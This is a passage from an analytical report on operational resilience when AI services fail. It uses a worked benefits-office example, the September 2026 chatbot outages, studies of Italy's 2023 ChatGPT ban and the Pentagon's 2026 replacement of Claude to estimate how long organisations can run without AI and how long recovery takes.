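The customer-service assistant backed by a staffed contact centre goes in Tier 2. If the firm cut the contact centre to save money, the assistant would move towards Tier 1, even though the assistant itself had not changed. Shelby also describes a provider whose model runs that assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical alone, but they would all fail together, so the firm should assess the provider as well as each use.

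The benefits office is harder to assign to a tier. Its staff can take over and it could install another model, which suggests Tier 2. That is right for a week-long outage, but in a month-long outage the backlog passes its limit on day 10, which makes the AI irreducible. A tier therefore means little unless the length of outage is specified.

Shelby's firmest claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People count as a fallback only if the firm employs enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise often enough to stay able to. In the formula, this is the difference between the capacity in the plan and the capacity on the day. If a drill showed that the benefits office's staff could handle only 200 cases a day, the time-to-survive would fall from 10 days to 7.5. With no staff at all, it would be 6. (A later section covers how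 people lose these skills.)

A written plan still has some value. A good manual might cut the office's training time from 20 days to 10, so that full capacity returned on day 34. But this shortens the time-to-recover without extending the time-to-survive, so Shelby is right not to count the manual as a working fallback.

Many firms do not seem to have tested their fallbacks. APRA (2026) examined a selection of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025 and found that some relied heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. Few had tested how they would leave or replace a critical provider. APRA gave no counts, but it had chosen large firms, which ought to be better prepared than most. APRA now expects firms to have a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation.

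### When the AI keeps answering

The benefits office example assumes that everyone knows when the AI stopped. In silent degradation, an AI system keeps answering while its answers get worse, so nobody knows when the failure began. Shelby describes a lender that gradually moves into a new group of customers, for whom its credit-scoring model is less accurate. The model still scores every application on time, so if the lender's impact tolerance covers only hours of downtime, the lender records no breach. An outside provider can cause the same problem by changing a model without telling its customers.

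The definition therefore needs a correctness threshold, which is the error rate at which the AI counts as lost even though it is still running. Time-to-survive and time-to-recover both start when the error rate crosses this threshold. The time until somebody notices, called the detection time, counts towards time-to-recover because nobody looks for a replacement before then.

The Prudential Regulation Authority already takes a similar view of data and systems that firms can't trust. A service that continues with "insufficient integrity" is outside its impact tolerance, and sometimes a firm would do less harm by suspending it.

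Suppose the benefits office's AI normally gets 2% of cases wrong and the office sets its threshold at 3%. One morning the error rate jumps to 10%, and nobody notices for four days. The office then switches the AI off. It has made 4,000 decisions since the errors began, of which about 400 are wrong, but it can't tell which ones. If it has to redo them all, they join the queue and leave room for only 2,000 more cases:

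2,000 ÷ 600 = 3.3 days

The office survives for 4 + 3.3 = 7.3 days from when the errors began. Switching to another model takes 4 + 15 = 19 days from the same point, so the margin is −11.7 days, compared with −5 after an ordinary outage. Each day that the errors go unnoticed reduces the margin by 1,000 ÷ 600 = 1.7 days. After six such days, the suspect decisions alone fill the tolerable backlog.

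The office can save time by narrowing down which decisions may be wrong. If it learns that the errors affected only one town, which accounts for a fifth of its cases, it has 800 decisions to redo and can last another 8.7 days after switching the AI off.

This calculation treats a wrong decision as a late one, which is reasonable only if the office can correct it. If some mistakes do permanent harm, the office also needs a limit on how many it makes. At a 10% error rate, it makes 80 more mistakes a day than usual. If it can tolerate 240 extra mistakes, it survives for three days, even if its queue is empty.

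Shelby recommends watching for changes in the AI's inputs, testing the AI on cases with known answers, and deciding in advance how bad its answers must get before the fallback takes over. Small increases in the error rate take the longest to detect. If supervisors check 50 random decisions a day, they will normally find one mistake. At a 10% error rate they will find about five, and should notice the problem within a day or two. At 4% they will find about two, and may need a week or more to rule out chance. A stricter threshold would catch small increases sooner, but a false alarm leaves 600 cases unanswered for each day that the AI is off.

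Even when an alarm is correct, the office has to decide whether to switch the AI off. Leaving the faulty AI on causes 80 extra mistakes a day, while switching it off delays 600 cases a day. Switching it off is better only if a mistake does at least roughly 7.5 times as much harm as a delay. That could well be true of wrongly refusing somebody a benefit, but it is unlikely to be true of a bad film recommendation.

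APRA found that few of the firms it examined had continuous monitoring that could detect a drifting model in time. Shelby concedes that such monitoring is much harder when a firm uses a model through an outside company's service, because the firm can't see inside the model or control when the version changes. For many services that depend on AI, detection time may be the least certain number in the calculation.

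### Who chooses the minimum level

The benefits office's margin depends heavily on how long it is willing to let people wait:

| Minimum service level | Time-to-survive | Margin after losing one provider | Margin after losing all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every case on the day it arrives | 0 days | −15 days | −44 days |
| Nobody waits more than 3 days | 5 days | −10 days | −39 days |
| Nobody waits more than 6 days | 10 days | −5 days | −34 days |
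| Nobody waits more than 12 days | 20 days | +5 days | −24 days |
| Nobody waits more than 6 days, but staff make shorter checks and handle 700 cases a day | 20 days | +5 days | −24 days |

An office with a negative margin can thus make it positive by declaring a 12-day wait acceptable. The wait might be acceptable, but the office is not a neutral judge because it benefits from a positive margin.

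In Britain, a firm's board approves its impact tolerances. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint paper with the Financial Conduct Authority, explains that the regulators left the choice to firms because firms differ in the number and kind of clients they serve, and because they believed boards would make better decisions if they had to use their own judgement. Australian firms also set their own tolerances, but APRA can order a firm to change them. It can also set tolerances itself, for one firm or a whole class of firms, where it finds a heightened risk or a material weakness.

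The right level also depends on whose harm counts. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives the example of a company that holds securities for investment firms. After six hours of disruption, its customers may be unable to settle their trades, and after eight, the damage to its reputation threatens the company. If the company needed seven hours to restore the service, the margin would be −1 hour for its customers and +1 hour for the company. British regulators ask for a tolerance for each kind of harm, and let firms concentrate on meeting the stricter one.

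Even the stricter figure may be too lenient for society as a whole. A ten-day delay that is a nuisance at one benefits office could leave many people without money for food if it happened at every office in the country. When the British regulators consulted on their rules, some respondents argued that disruption to several services at once was more likely to threaten financial stability than disruption to one. The regulators kept a separate tolerance for each service but told firms to consider related services when setting it.

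PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report by the American president's science advisers, proposed setting minimum levels of service for whole sectors, so that no more than X people would be without a service for more than Y days. PCAST left X and Y for government agencies and companies in each sector to agree on.

For the benefits office, a rule that nobody may wait more than six days gives a time-to-survive of 10 days. If up to 3,000 people may wait longer than six days, the time-to-survive rises to 15 days, just long enough to install another company's model. Setting such a rule means stating openly how many people may go without a timely decision, but it doesn't settle who they should be. If 300 of each day's cases are urgent, the staff can decide all of those on the day they arrive for as long as necessary, but they can decide only 100 of the other 700 each day.

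Demand is also partly a choice. Perhaps the office received only 500 cases a day before it had AI, because applying was more trouble. With the same staff and the same tolerable backlog, it could have lasted 6,000 ÷ 100 = 60 days. Its time-to-survive has since fallen to 10 days, even though no one lost their job. In an emergency, the office might restrict applications to 500 a day and restore its time-to-survive to 60 days, longer than the 44 it needs to train replacements. People who expect societies to adapt to losing AI are partly counting on this kind of rationing. Whoever sets the minimum level has to decide whether turning away 500 people a day still counts as survival.

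## Estimating how long a sector can run without AI

The benefits office could calculate its time-to-survive because it knew how many cases its staff could handle without AI. Most organisations have never had to find out how much work their staff could do without it. No sector appears to have lost all its AI for weeks, so the evidence comes from shorter interruptions, rehearsals and people's judgement.

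### Registers of AI dependencies

An analyst first needs to know which services use AI and what they use it for. A useful register would list, for each important service, the model it uses, how much work the staff could do without that model, and how long the work can wait. Suppose an insurer's claims staff could process a third of the usual claims without AI, and customers can wait five days. By the backlog formula, the department could run for 5 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 7.5 days without AI.

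The "third" is a guess until the staff have tried it. A register is more reliable for counting who depended on a particular model. That count matters a great deal if two hospitals cancel appointments during an outage, because they could be two of the three hospitals using the model or two of three hundred.

Few registers could supply that count today because, as Shelby noted, firms often leave AI out of them. When three of the largest AI services failed at the same time in September 2026, there was no list of the hospitals, banks and offices affected.

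### The outage of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (SpaceXAI's chatbot) all had outages on the same Thursday. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that writes and tests software largely on its own.

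| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:00 | about 3.5 hours for some of its services |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 hours 12 minutes, with a first fix at 15:17 |

All three had problems at the same time for about an hour and a half. The Slovenian magazine Monitor reported in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) that Grok's outage lasted only about two hours, which would shorten the overlap to about an hour.

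Plenty of AI kept working. Anthropic's list of failing Claude models, reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), includes none of the smaller Sonnet or Haiku models, though Sonnet 5 had a separate 19-minute incident earlier that day. By 15:25, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems. Google never announced an outage of its Gemini chatbot, as Schoon observed in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026), although some users complained and Monitor counted it as a brief fourth failure. OpenAI's incident covered parts of ChatGPT and Codex, so companies whose software connects directly to OpenAI's models may not have noticed anything.

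This makes the day a poor test of losing all externally supplied models. It was closer to several partial losses of a single provider, and a customer with a second account could often have carried on. No one has confirmed a common cause. (A later section deals with suppliers that several AI companies share.)

The documented harm is slight. An automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor mentions no physical harm and classes the damage as economic (*Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026)). *Monitor*'s examples of hardship were Slovenians who had to proofread their own texts and write their own code. OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might need to pair their phones with it again.

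No one appears to have documented a bank, hospital or public service that fell below its minimum level that day. This is only mildly reassuring, because reporters were mostly watching the AI companies' status pages and counting complaints, and neither would have shown a benefits office falling 200 cases behind.

Some earlier incidents lasted longer. IsDown's *Elevated Errors on Codex* (2025) reports that Codex had errors for about 12 hours on 22 November 2025, but that was a Saturday. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) reports a March 2026 incident that lasted 9 hours and 46 minutes and raised error rates on two Claude models. The error rate had returned to normal nearly three hours before Anthropic declared the problem over, and some requests still succeed when error rates are raised.

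Researchers could use the coding-agent outages of 2025 and 2026 to estimate how much programmers now depend on these tools, but no published study appears to have measured how developers' output changed during any of them.

AI companies also publish the percentage of time their services are available. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives about 99.05% for Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, over the 90 days to late April. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption. In early September, Notebookcheck calculated about 8 hours of disruption in 90 days for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude's website.

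Total downtime is of little use for estimating time-to-survive, because 20 hours could be one long outage or sixty 20-minute outages. Reported totals can also omit incidents. On 4 September, OpenAI's status page showed 100% availability for Codex over the previous 90 days, even though an incident had affected four of its components the day before.

### Counting outages from users' complaints

Complaints offer a way to check the companies' own figures. Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a day as a "high-signal disruption day" for a service if it received more than ten times its median number of daily reports over that period.

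Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the fourth and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day when two services had problems counts twice. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* described this as a surge in outages, but much of the increase could come from growth in users. Suppose one user in a thousand complains about a chatbot on an ordinary day. The chatbot gets 20 complaints a day when it has 20,000 users, and 300 once it has grown to 300,000. If it got 20 a day for most of the period, the median is 20, and every ordinary day after the growth counts as a disruption, even though the chatbot is as reliable as before.

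Claude's history looks uncomfortably like this. It received almost no reports in early 2025, and a steady flow began only in mid-July. If the flow then kept growing, the median for the whole period would be about the level of late August 2025, well before most of the growth. Excluding Claude, the count for early 2026 is 12, compared with at most six a year earlier, which is still at least a doubling, but the numbers are very small.

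ChatGPT has the opposite problem, because its median is so high that only a very large spike counts. It had four of the five largest days in the data for AI services, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but added only two days to the count for early 2026.

The number of complaints is also a poor guide to how serious an outage is. On 3 September, ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 US reports on Downdetector and Claude at about 1,400, although Claude's outage lasted longer. Gemini drew around 500 without any confirmed outage. Because Downdetector's counts rely on reports from users, they can also miss failures in automated systems, such as hospital software that gets no response from a model.

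Ookla's data are most useful to a researcher studying time-to-survive for identifying the days on which to look for services that struggled. They don't include the length of each outage or its effect on anyone's work.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers have measured how losing AI affects work in one case, which is now quite old. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare changes in Italian programmers' work with changes elsewhere. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps a public record of much of that work.

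*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data on more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France to study Italy's ChatGPT ban. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also searched more for ways around the ban, which the paper suggested took up working time.

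The 50% figure is the fall in the daily chance that a developer published a release (a packaged version of a program for others to download), from about 2.4% to 1.2%. This is a narrower measure than output. The study's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 10% to 90% for the size of the fall. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and even their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly.

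A year later, the same researchers replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured whether a developer produced anything on a given day. They found no significant overall change. Experienced developers' general output held up. Italians closed about a third fewer "issues" (bug reports and requests), though few users close one on any given day. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes.

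Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors they couldn't spot. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. A ban on the much better models of 2026 probably wouldn't help novices in the same way.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) examined a longer period in *Beyond Code* and reached a different result for novices. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4%, with the largest effect among the less experienced. They argue that a few days are too short to judge software development, which goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing.

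| Study | Developers | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | over 8,000 | 2 working days before, 2 after the ban began | chance of a release on a given day | down about 50% among those listing an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | over 36,000 | 4 working days before, 4 after the ban began | chance of any output on a given day | no overall change; up among novices |
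| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | new projects, code changes and proposed changes | down 6.4% |

The results conflict less than they seem to. A team could postpone a release for two days while its members kept coding as usual, which would fit both of Kreitmeir and Raschky's papers. Novices might also have done well for a few days and then got stuck on harder problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky did find that the novices' gains peaked two days after the ban and then shrank. But the measures and the control countries also differ, so the length of the window may not fully explain the conflict.

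The 6.4% figure is the most useful of these for estimating time-to-survive because it covers the whole ban. Over 20 working days, it amounts to about 1.3 days of lost work. A software team that could tolerate being five working days behind could go about 78 working days (5 ÷ 0.064) without ChatGPT, or more than 15 weeks.

The 15-week figure applies to losing one chatbot in 2023, so it is a poor guide to losing AI today. Italians could still use GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, as well as Claude and Google's Bard, and many could get round the ban. Programmers also relied on AI much less then than they do now. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an estimate that, by the end of 2024, American developers were using AI to write about 30% of the functions (small, self-contained pieces of code) in their contributions to open-source Python projects.

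### Four days without language models

Researchers can also ask people to stop using AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at KAIST, a South Korean university, that asked frequent users of language models who scored highly on a scale of dependence to go without them for four consecutive working days. Whenever participants felt the urge to use a model, they recorded what they had wanted it for and how they would manage instead. The analysis covers ten people: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher.

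Everyone in the analysis got through the four days, though partly by doing less. Some postponed tasks until after the study, and others dropped them. One graduate student decided that emails to a professor didn't need perfect English. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, and the English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Some asked other people for help, which they had expected to be awkward, and two found it more useful than asking a model.

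In the terms used here, the participants let a backlog grow and lowered their minimum service level. Both are reasonable for four days. But they knew when they would get AI back, which made postponing work safer than it would be in a real outage. People who choose when to give up AI will also tend to choose a quiet week, and one student said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due that week.

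Ten people are too few to represent a profession, and Oh and colleagues did not set out to measure output. Their study is more useful as a guide for a larger one, which should record lowered standards as well as finished tasks and continue past the fourth day to capture postponed work.

### Outages that end before anything fails

All of these interruptions were short compared with the losses that people worry about. If a bank loses its AI for three hours and copes, the outage shows only that the bank's time-to-survive is longer than three hours. It could be four hours or forty weeks. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while many patients are still alive.

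The bank ran for three hours without failing, so it should count as evidence about those three hours only. Recording three hours as its time-to-survive would be wrong, because it might have lasted longer. Leaving it out would also be wrong, because the data would then contain only services that failed quickly.

Imagine ten offices that each lost their AI once:

| Number of offices | Hours without AI | What happened |
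|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | AI returned, office still coping |
| 1 | 2 | office failed |
| 2 | 3 | AI returned, office still coping |
| 1 | 4 | office failed |
| 2 | 5 | AI returned, office still coping |
| 1 | 12 | AI returned, office still coping |

The two offices that failed lasted three hours on average. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for censored data, uses all ten. At each failure, the analyst works out what share of the offices still without AI got past that point, and then multiplies the shares together. Seven offices were still without AI at two hours, and six of them got past it. Four were still without AI at four hours, and three got past it:

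6/7 × 3/4 = 0.64

An estimated 64% of such offices can last more than four hours without AI. The estimate stays at 64% until hour 12, although only one office went without AI for more than five hours. After hour 12, the method gives no estimate.

The same calculation can give a time-to-survive for a sector. If the sector needs at least 80% of its offices working to meet its minimum service level, it survives until hour four, when the estimated share drops from 86% to 64%. This treats the offices as equally important and assumes that they neither help nor harm one another.

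To say anything about the following weeks, the analyst has to assume how the risk of failure changes over time. The simplest assumption is that it stays constant. The ten offices spent 37 hours without AI between them and two failed, so the average time-to-survive would be 37 ÷ 2 = 18.5 hours. The share of offices still working after two weeks, or 336 hours, would be

e^(−336 ÷ 18.5) ≈ 0.00000001

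which is about one office in 77 million. But perhaps 36% of offices are fragile and fail within hours, while the others can work by hand for as long as they need to. In that case, 64% would still be working after two weeks. Data on ten offices over at most 12 hours can't show which of these is closer to the truth.

Collecting more short outages doesn't solve the problem. The benefits office, which has a time-to-survive of ten days, would get through sixty four-hour outages without failing, even though they add up to ten days without AI. The AI helps clear the backlog after each outage, so the queue never gets near its limit. Short outages can also miss work that comes up only occasionally. A company that uses AI to prepare its monthly payroll could lose the AI for three weeks before anyone noticed.

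A record without failures doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate, even for outages of a few hours. If 30 services all survive a three-hour outage, the share of such services that would fail in one could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A short outage is much more informative if someone records how much work the staff got through, because that makes it possible to estimate how long they could continue without AI, even if nothing failed. The benefits office receives 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day, or 125 an hour. Suppose its staff handle 150 cases during a three-hour outage, while 375 arrive. The backlog grows by 75 an hour, or 600 a day, and would reach the limit of 6,000 after ten days.

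The estimate assumes that staff will work at the same speed throughout. They may be slow in the first few hours because they expect the AI to come back, like the KAIST participants who put off their tasks. They may speed up with practice, then slow down again after several weeks of overtime. They could therefore be faster or slower on the tenth day than on the first afternoon.

The Kaplan–Meier method also requires that interruptions end for reasons unrelated to how well people are coping. That is reasonable when Anthropic repairs its own network, but not when a manager stops a rehearsal because the queue is becoming dangerous, since the rehearsal then counts as a success just before it would have failed. Oh and colleagues excluded an eleventh participant for not following the study's rules. If that person was unable to stop using AI, the study lost its only clear case of failure.

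### Drills and structured expert estimates

A drill can last longer than any outage so far. Managers can also choose which loss to rehearse, including the loss of AI built into other products, which ordinary outages don't test. But switching off all the AI in an important service for a month could do real harm.

Managers could limit the harm by switching AI off for only part of the staff. In the benefits office, they could pick a tenth of the staff at random and have them work without AI for four weeks. That team would receive 100 cases a day and finish perhaps 40, and the rest of the office would take the other 60. Managers would learn how the team's speed and error rate changed over the four weeks, and claimants would hardly notice. Picking the team at random matters because volunteers would probably be the people most comfortable without AI.

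The results would still be somewhat optimistic, because the team could ask colleagues who have AI for help, everyone would know when the drill ends, and the office's suppliers would still have their own AI. But the office would have no reason to take emergency measures, such as cancelling holidays or simplifying its checks, that might keep it going for longer if it really lost AI.

When a loss cannot be rehearsed, the estimate has to come from expert judgement. A manager who is simply asked how long the office could last may be too optimistic, as Ford's suppliers were. In a structured estimate, several experts separately give a range for every quantity before they discuss it. They also answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, such as how many cases the staff will finish on the first day of a drill. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges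 on the test questions were narrow and usually contained the right answer.

Experts who accurately predict the first day without AI may still be wrong about the sixth week, so it helps to ask them for the parts of the calculation instead of the final number. They might put the office's capacity without AI at 300 to 600 cases a day and its tolerable backlog at 4,000 to 8,000 cases. At worst, the backlog would grow by 700 cases a day and the office would last 4,000 ÷ 700 = 5.7 days. At best, it would grow by 400 a day and the office would last 8,000 ÷ 400 = 20 days.

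If a drill then shows that the staff can keep up 400 cases a day, the range narrows to between 6.7 and 13.3 days. The office needs 15 days to install another company's model, so its margin is negative whichever expert is right about how large a backlog is tolerable.

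## Estimating how long it takes to replace AI

In the invented example of the benefits office, installing another company's model takes 15 days and replacing the AI with people takes 44. A real office estimating these times could easily leave out a step. Installing software is often the quickest part. Somebody first has to notice the failure and decide what to do, and afterwards somebody has to approve the replacement and the staff have to get used to it.

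### Three routes to recovery

A service can recover in three ways. The provider can restore the original model, another model can replace it, or people can resume the work using simpler software. The table divides each route into stages, using the benefits office's figures.

| Stage | Provider restores service | Another model takes over | People take the work back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the loss | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
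| Deciding what to do | 0 days | 2 days | 0 days |
| Switching | as long as the repair takes | 1 day | 20 days of training |
| Approval | 0 days | 9 days | 0 days |
| Regaining full capacity | 0 days | 3 days | 24 days |
| Total | the repair time | 15 days | 44 days |

The office will recover by whichever route finishes first:

time-to-recover = shortest total among the routes that are still open

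The loss scenario determines which routes are open. In an ordinary outage at one provider, all three routes are open, and the provider's repair is usually the fastest because it takes hours. A bankruptcy or a decision that nobody should trust the model any more closes the provider route. After the loss of all AI, only the human route is left.

The formula also assumes that the office starts on every route at once, but managers may wait for the provider, particularly if it keeps promising a repair by the next day. If they wait five days before looking for another model, the replacement will be ready on day 20 instead of day 15, and the backlog will reach 12,000 cases instead of 9,000. Starting on the first day wastes some money if the repair comes quickly, but that may be worthwhile when the time-to-survive is only 10 days.

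### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The best-documented case of replacing an AI model is the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026. That February, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). It ran there through a partnership with the software company Palantir. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified systems.

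Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, and argued that a supplier should not be able to restrict the military's lawful use of a critical tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Neither side gave way, and on 27 February President Trump announced a six-month phase-out and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (WBHM, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*).

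A 6 March memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set a 180-day limit. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reported that Davies allowed exemptions for critical national-security work "where no viable alternative exists". She also told officials to start with the systems behind the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence.

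Estimates of how long the replacement would take varied widely. Those in the table come from Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) and a Reuters report in Air Force Times.

| Source | What had to happen | Estimated time |
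|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Swap one model for another on a classified network | minutes |
| The Pentagon's AI chief, in Bloomberg Government | Start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran operations | more than a month |
| People familiar with the dispute, in Defense One | Regain an equally powerful tool on classified networks | three months or longer |
| A contractor's chief executive, in Air Force Times | Certify a new system in place of an existing one | 12 to 18 months |

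These estimates can all be right, because they cover different stages of the work. Any of them could be given in answer to "how long would it take to replace Claude?", since the question doesn't specify which stages to count.

The Pentagon's staff had meanwhile begun to manage without Claude. By mid-March, some were searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Others delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. One person familiar with Maven told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model. The developers who might have used Claude Code for such rebuilding were losing that too. (The next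 section covers repairs that themselves need AI.)

A surprising amount of time went on passing the order down. On 2 April, Davies issued a second memo, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) gives the dates on which the order reached each level:

- 2 April: Davies's second memo
- 21 May: the Air Force's own order, which was less than a page long
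- 9 July: a notice from the Air Force's research laboratory to its contractors
- 1 August: the contractors' deadline for reporting where they used Anthropic's products
- 1 September: their deadline for removing them

The laboratory issued its notice 98 days into the 152 days between the first date and the last. Its contractors then had 23 days to find the products and 31 days to remove them. Some contractors had heard earlier, and other parts of the defence industry moved faster. The arms manufacturer General Atomics, for example, had alerted its suppliers in April, in its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026).

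Even finding the products was difficult, because a contractor may not know which of its applications use Claude. The Pentagon had ordered the removal before anyone had a full list of the affected products.

### Where things stood after six months

The six months Trump had announced ended on 27 August. Two weeks later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven had moved "months ago".

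On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The report came 220 days after the original announcement, which had allowed 181 days. A week later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the military had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026).

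The legal position kept changing during those months. In March, a federal judge halted the supply-chain designation (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*). The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws. On 27 August, a federal court in California set one designation aside, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November, Morse thought the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

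Any of these rulings could have reopened the provider route, and some people planned for that. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters in March that the agency would go slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and leaving in a way that would let them return. The benefits office has the same problem when it waits for its provider's repair, because nobody wants to pay for a replacement that may not be needed.

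The case is a weak test of a sudden loss because Claude kept working during the phase-out. The military went on using it in operations against Iran while others prepared the replacements. The 220 days therefore measure an orderly move, made under political pressure but without a growing backlog. An emergency might have sped up the approvals, but people would have had to work in Excel until they came through.

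The reports of success come from people with a stake in it. Michael had predicted minimal disruption, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*, and Sankar's company sells Maven. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. But one official told Vincent anonymously that tasks that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. Much of this gap could be due to missing features, since the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal didn't let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. No one appears to have published a comparison of the old and new models on the military's own tasks.

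### Swapping the model and retraining the people

Scientific American predicted in March that replacing Claude with another model would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. A source close to Palantir called the swap "simple". Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, explained that each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have used one for months know which answers to check. With a new model, they may look for Claude's mistakes and miss the new ones. Kahn expected the most trouble for the heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate workflows.

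Her argument is plausible, and it adds to the last stage of recovery, because a service can be back at full speed while its error rate is still too high. But the public dates suggest that much of the delay came before retraining could begin. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, but SecurityWeek reported that some of Anthropic's rivals still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified work. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, and later that month 25 heavy users from military commands and intelligence operations were testing possible replacements, according to JBizNews' *Pentagon Tests Rival AI Models In Race To Replace Anthropic*. The tests ran on a platform separate from Maven, The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 May.

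If Maven changed models only after those tests, the change took at least three months, which fits the estimate in Defense One quite well. The figure of 12 to 18 months looks too long for Maven, perhaps because the military kept the platform and changed only the model inside it. A system built entirely around Claude might have needed the full certification. Officials could also have sped up the approvals, since the Pentagon sets its own rules for them.

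Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets and missiles, expected minimal impact from the ban because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Michael himself said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on only one. Having a second model already approved and in use removes most of the stages of recovery, unless both models are lost.

### People who used to do the work

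None of this tells us much about replacing AI with people, because the Pentagon was always going to replace one AI model with others. Going back to older software might have been hard too. Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military once used to analyse data, its AI chief said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. If nobody has maintained those systems, the military would have to restore them before using them again.

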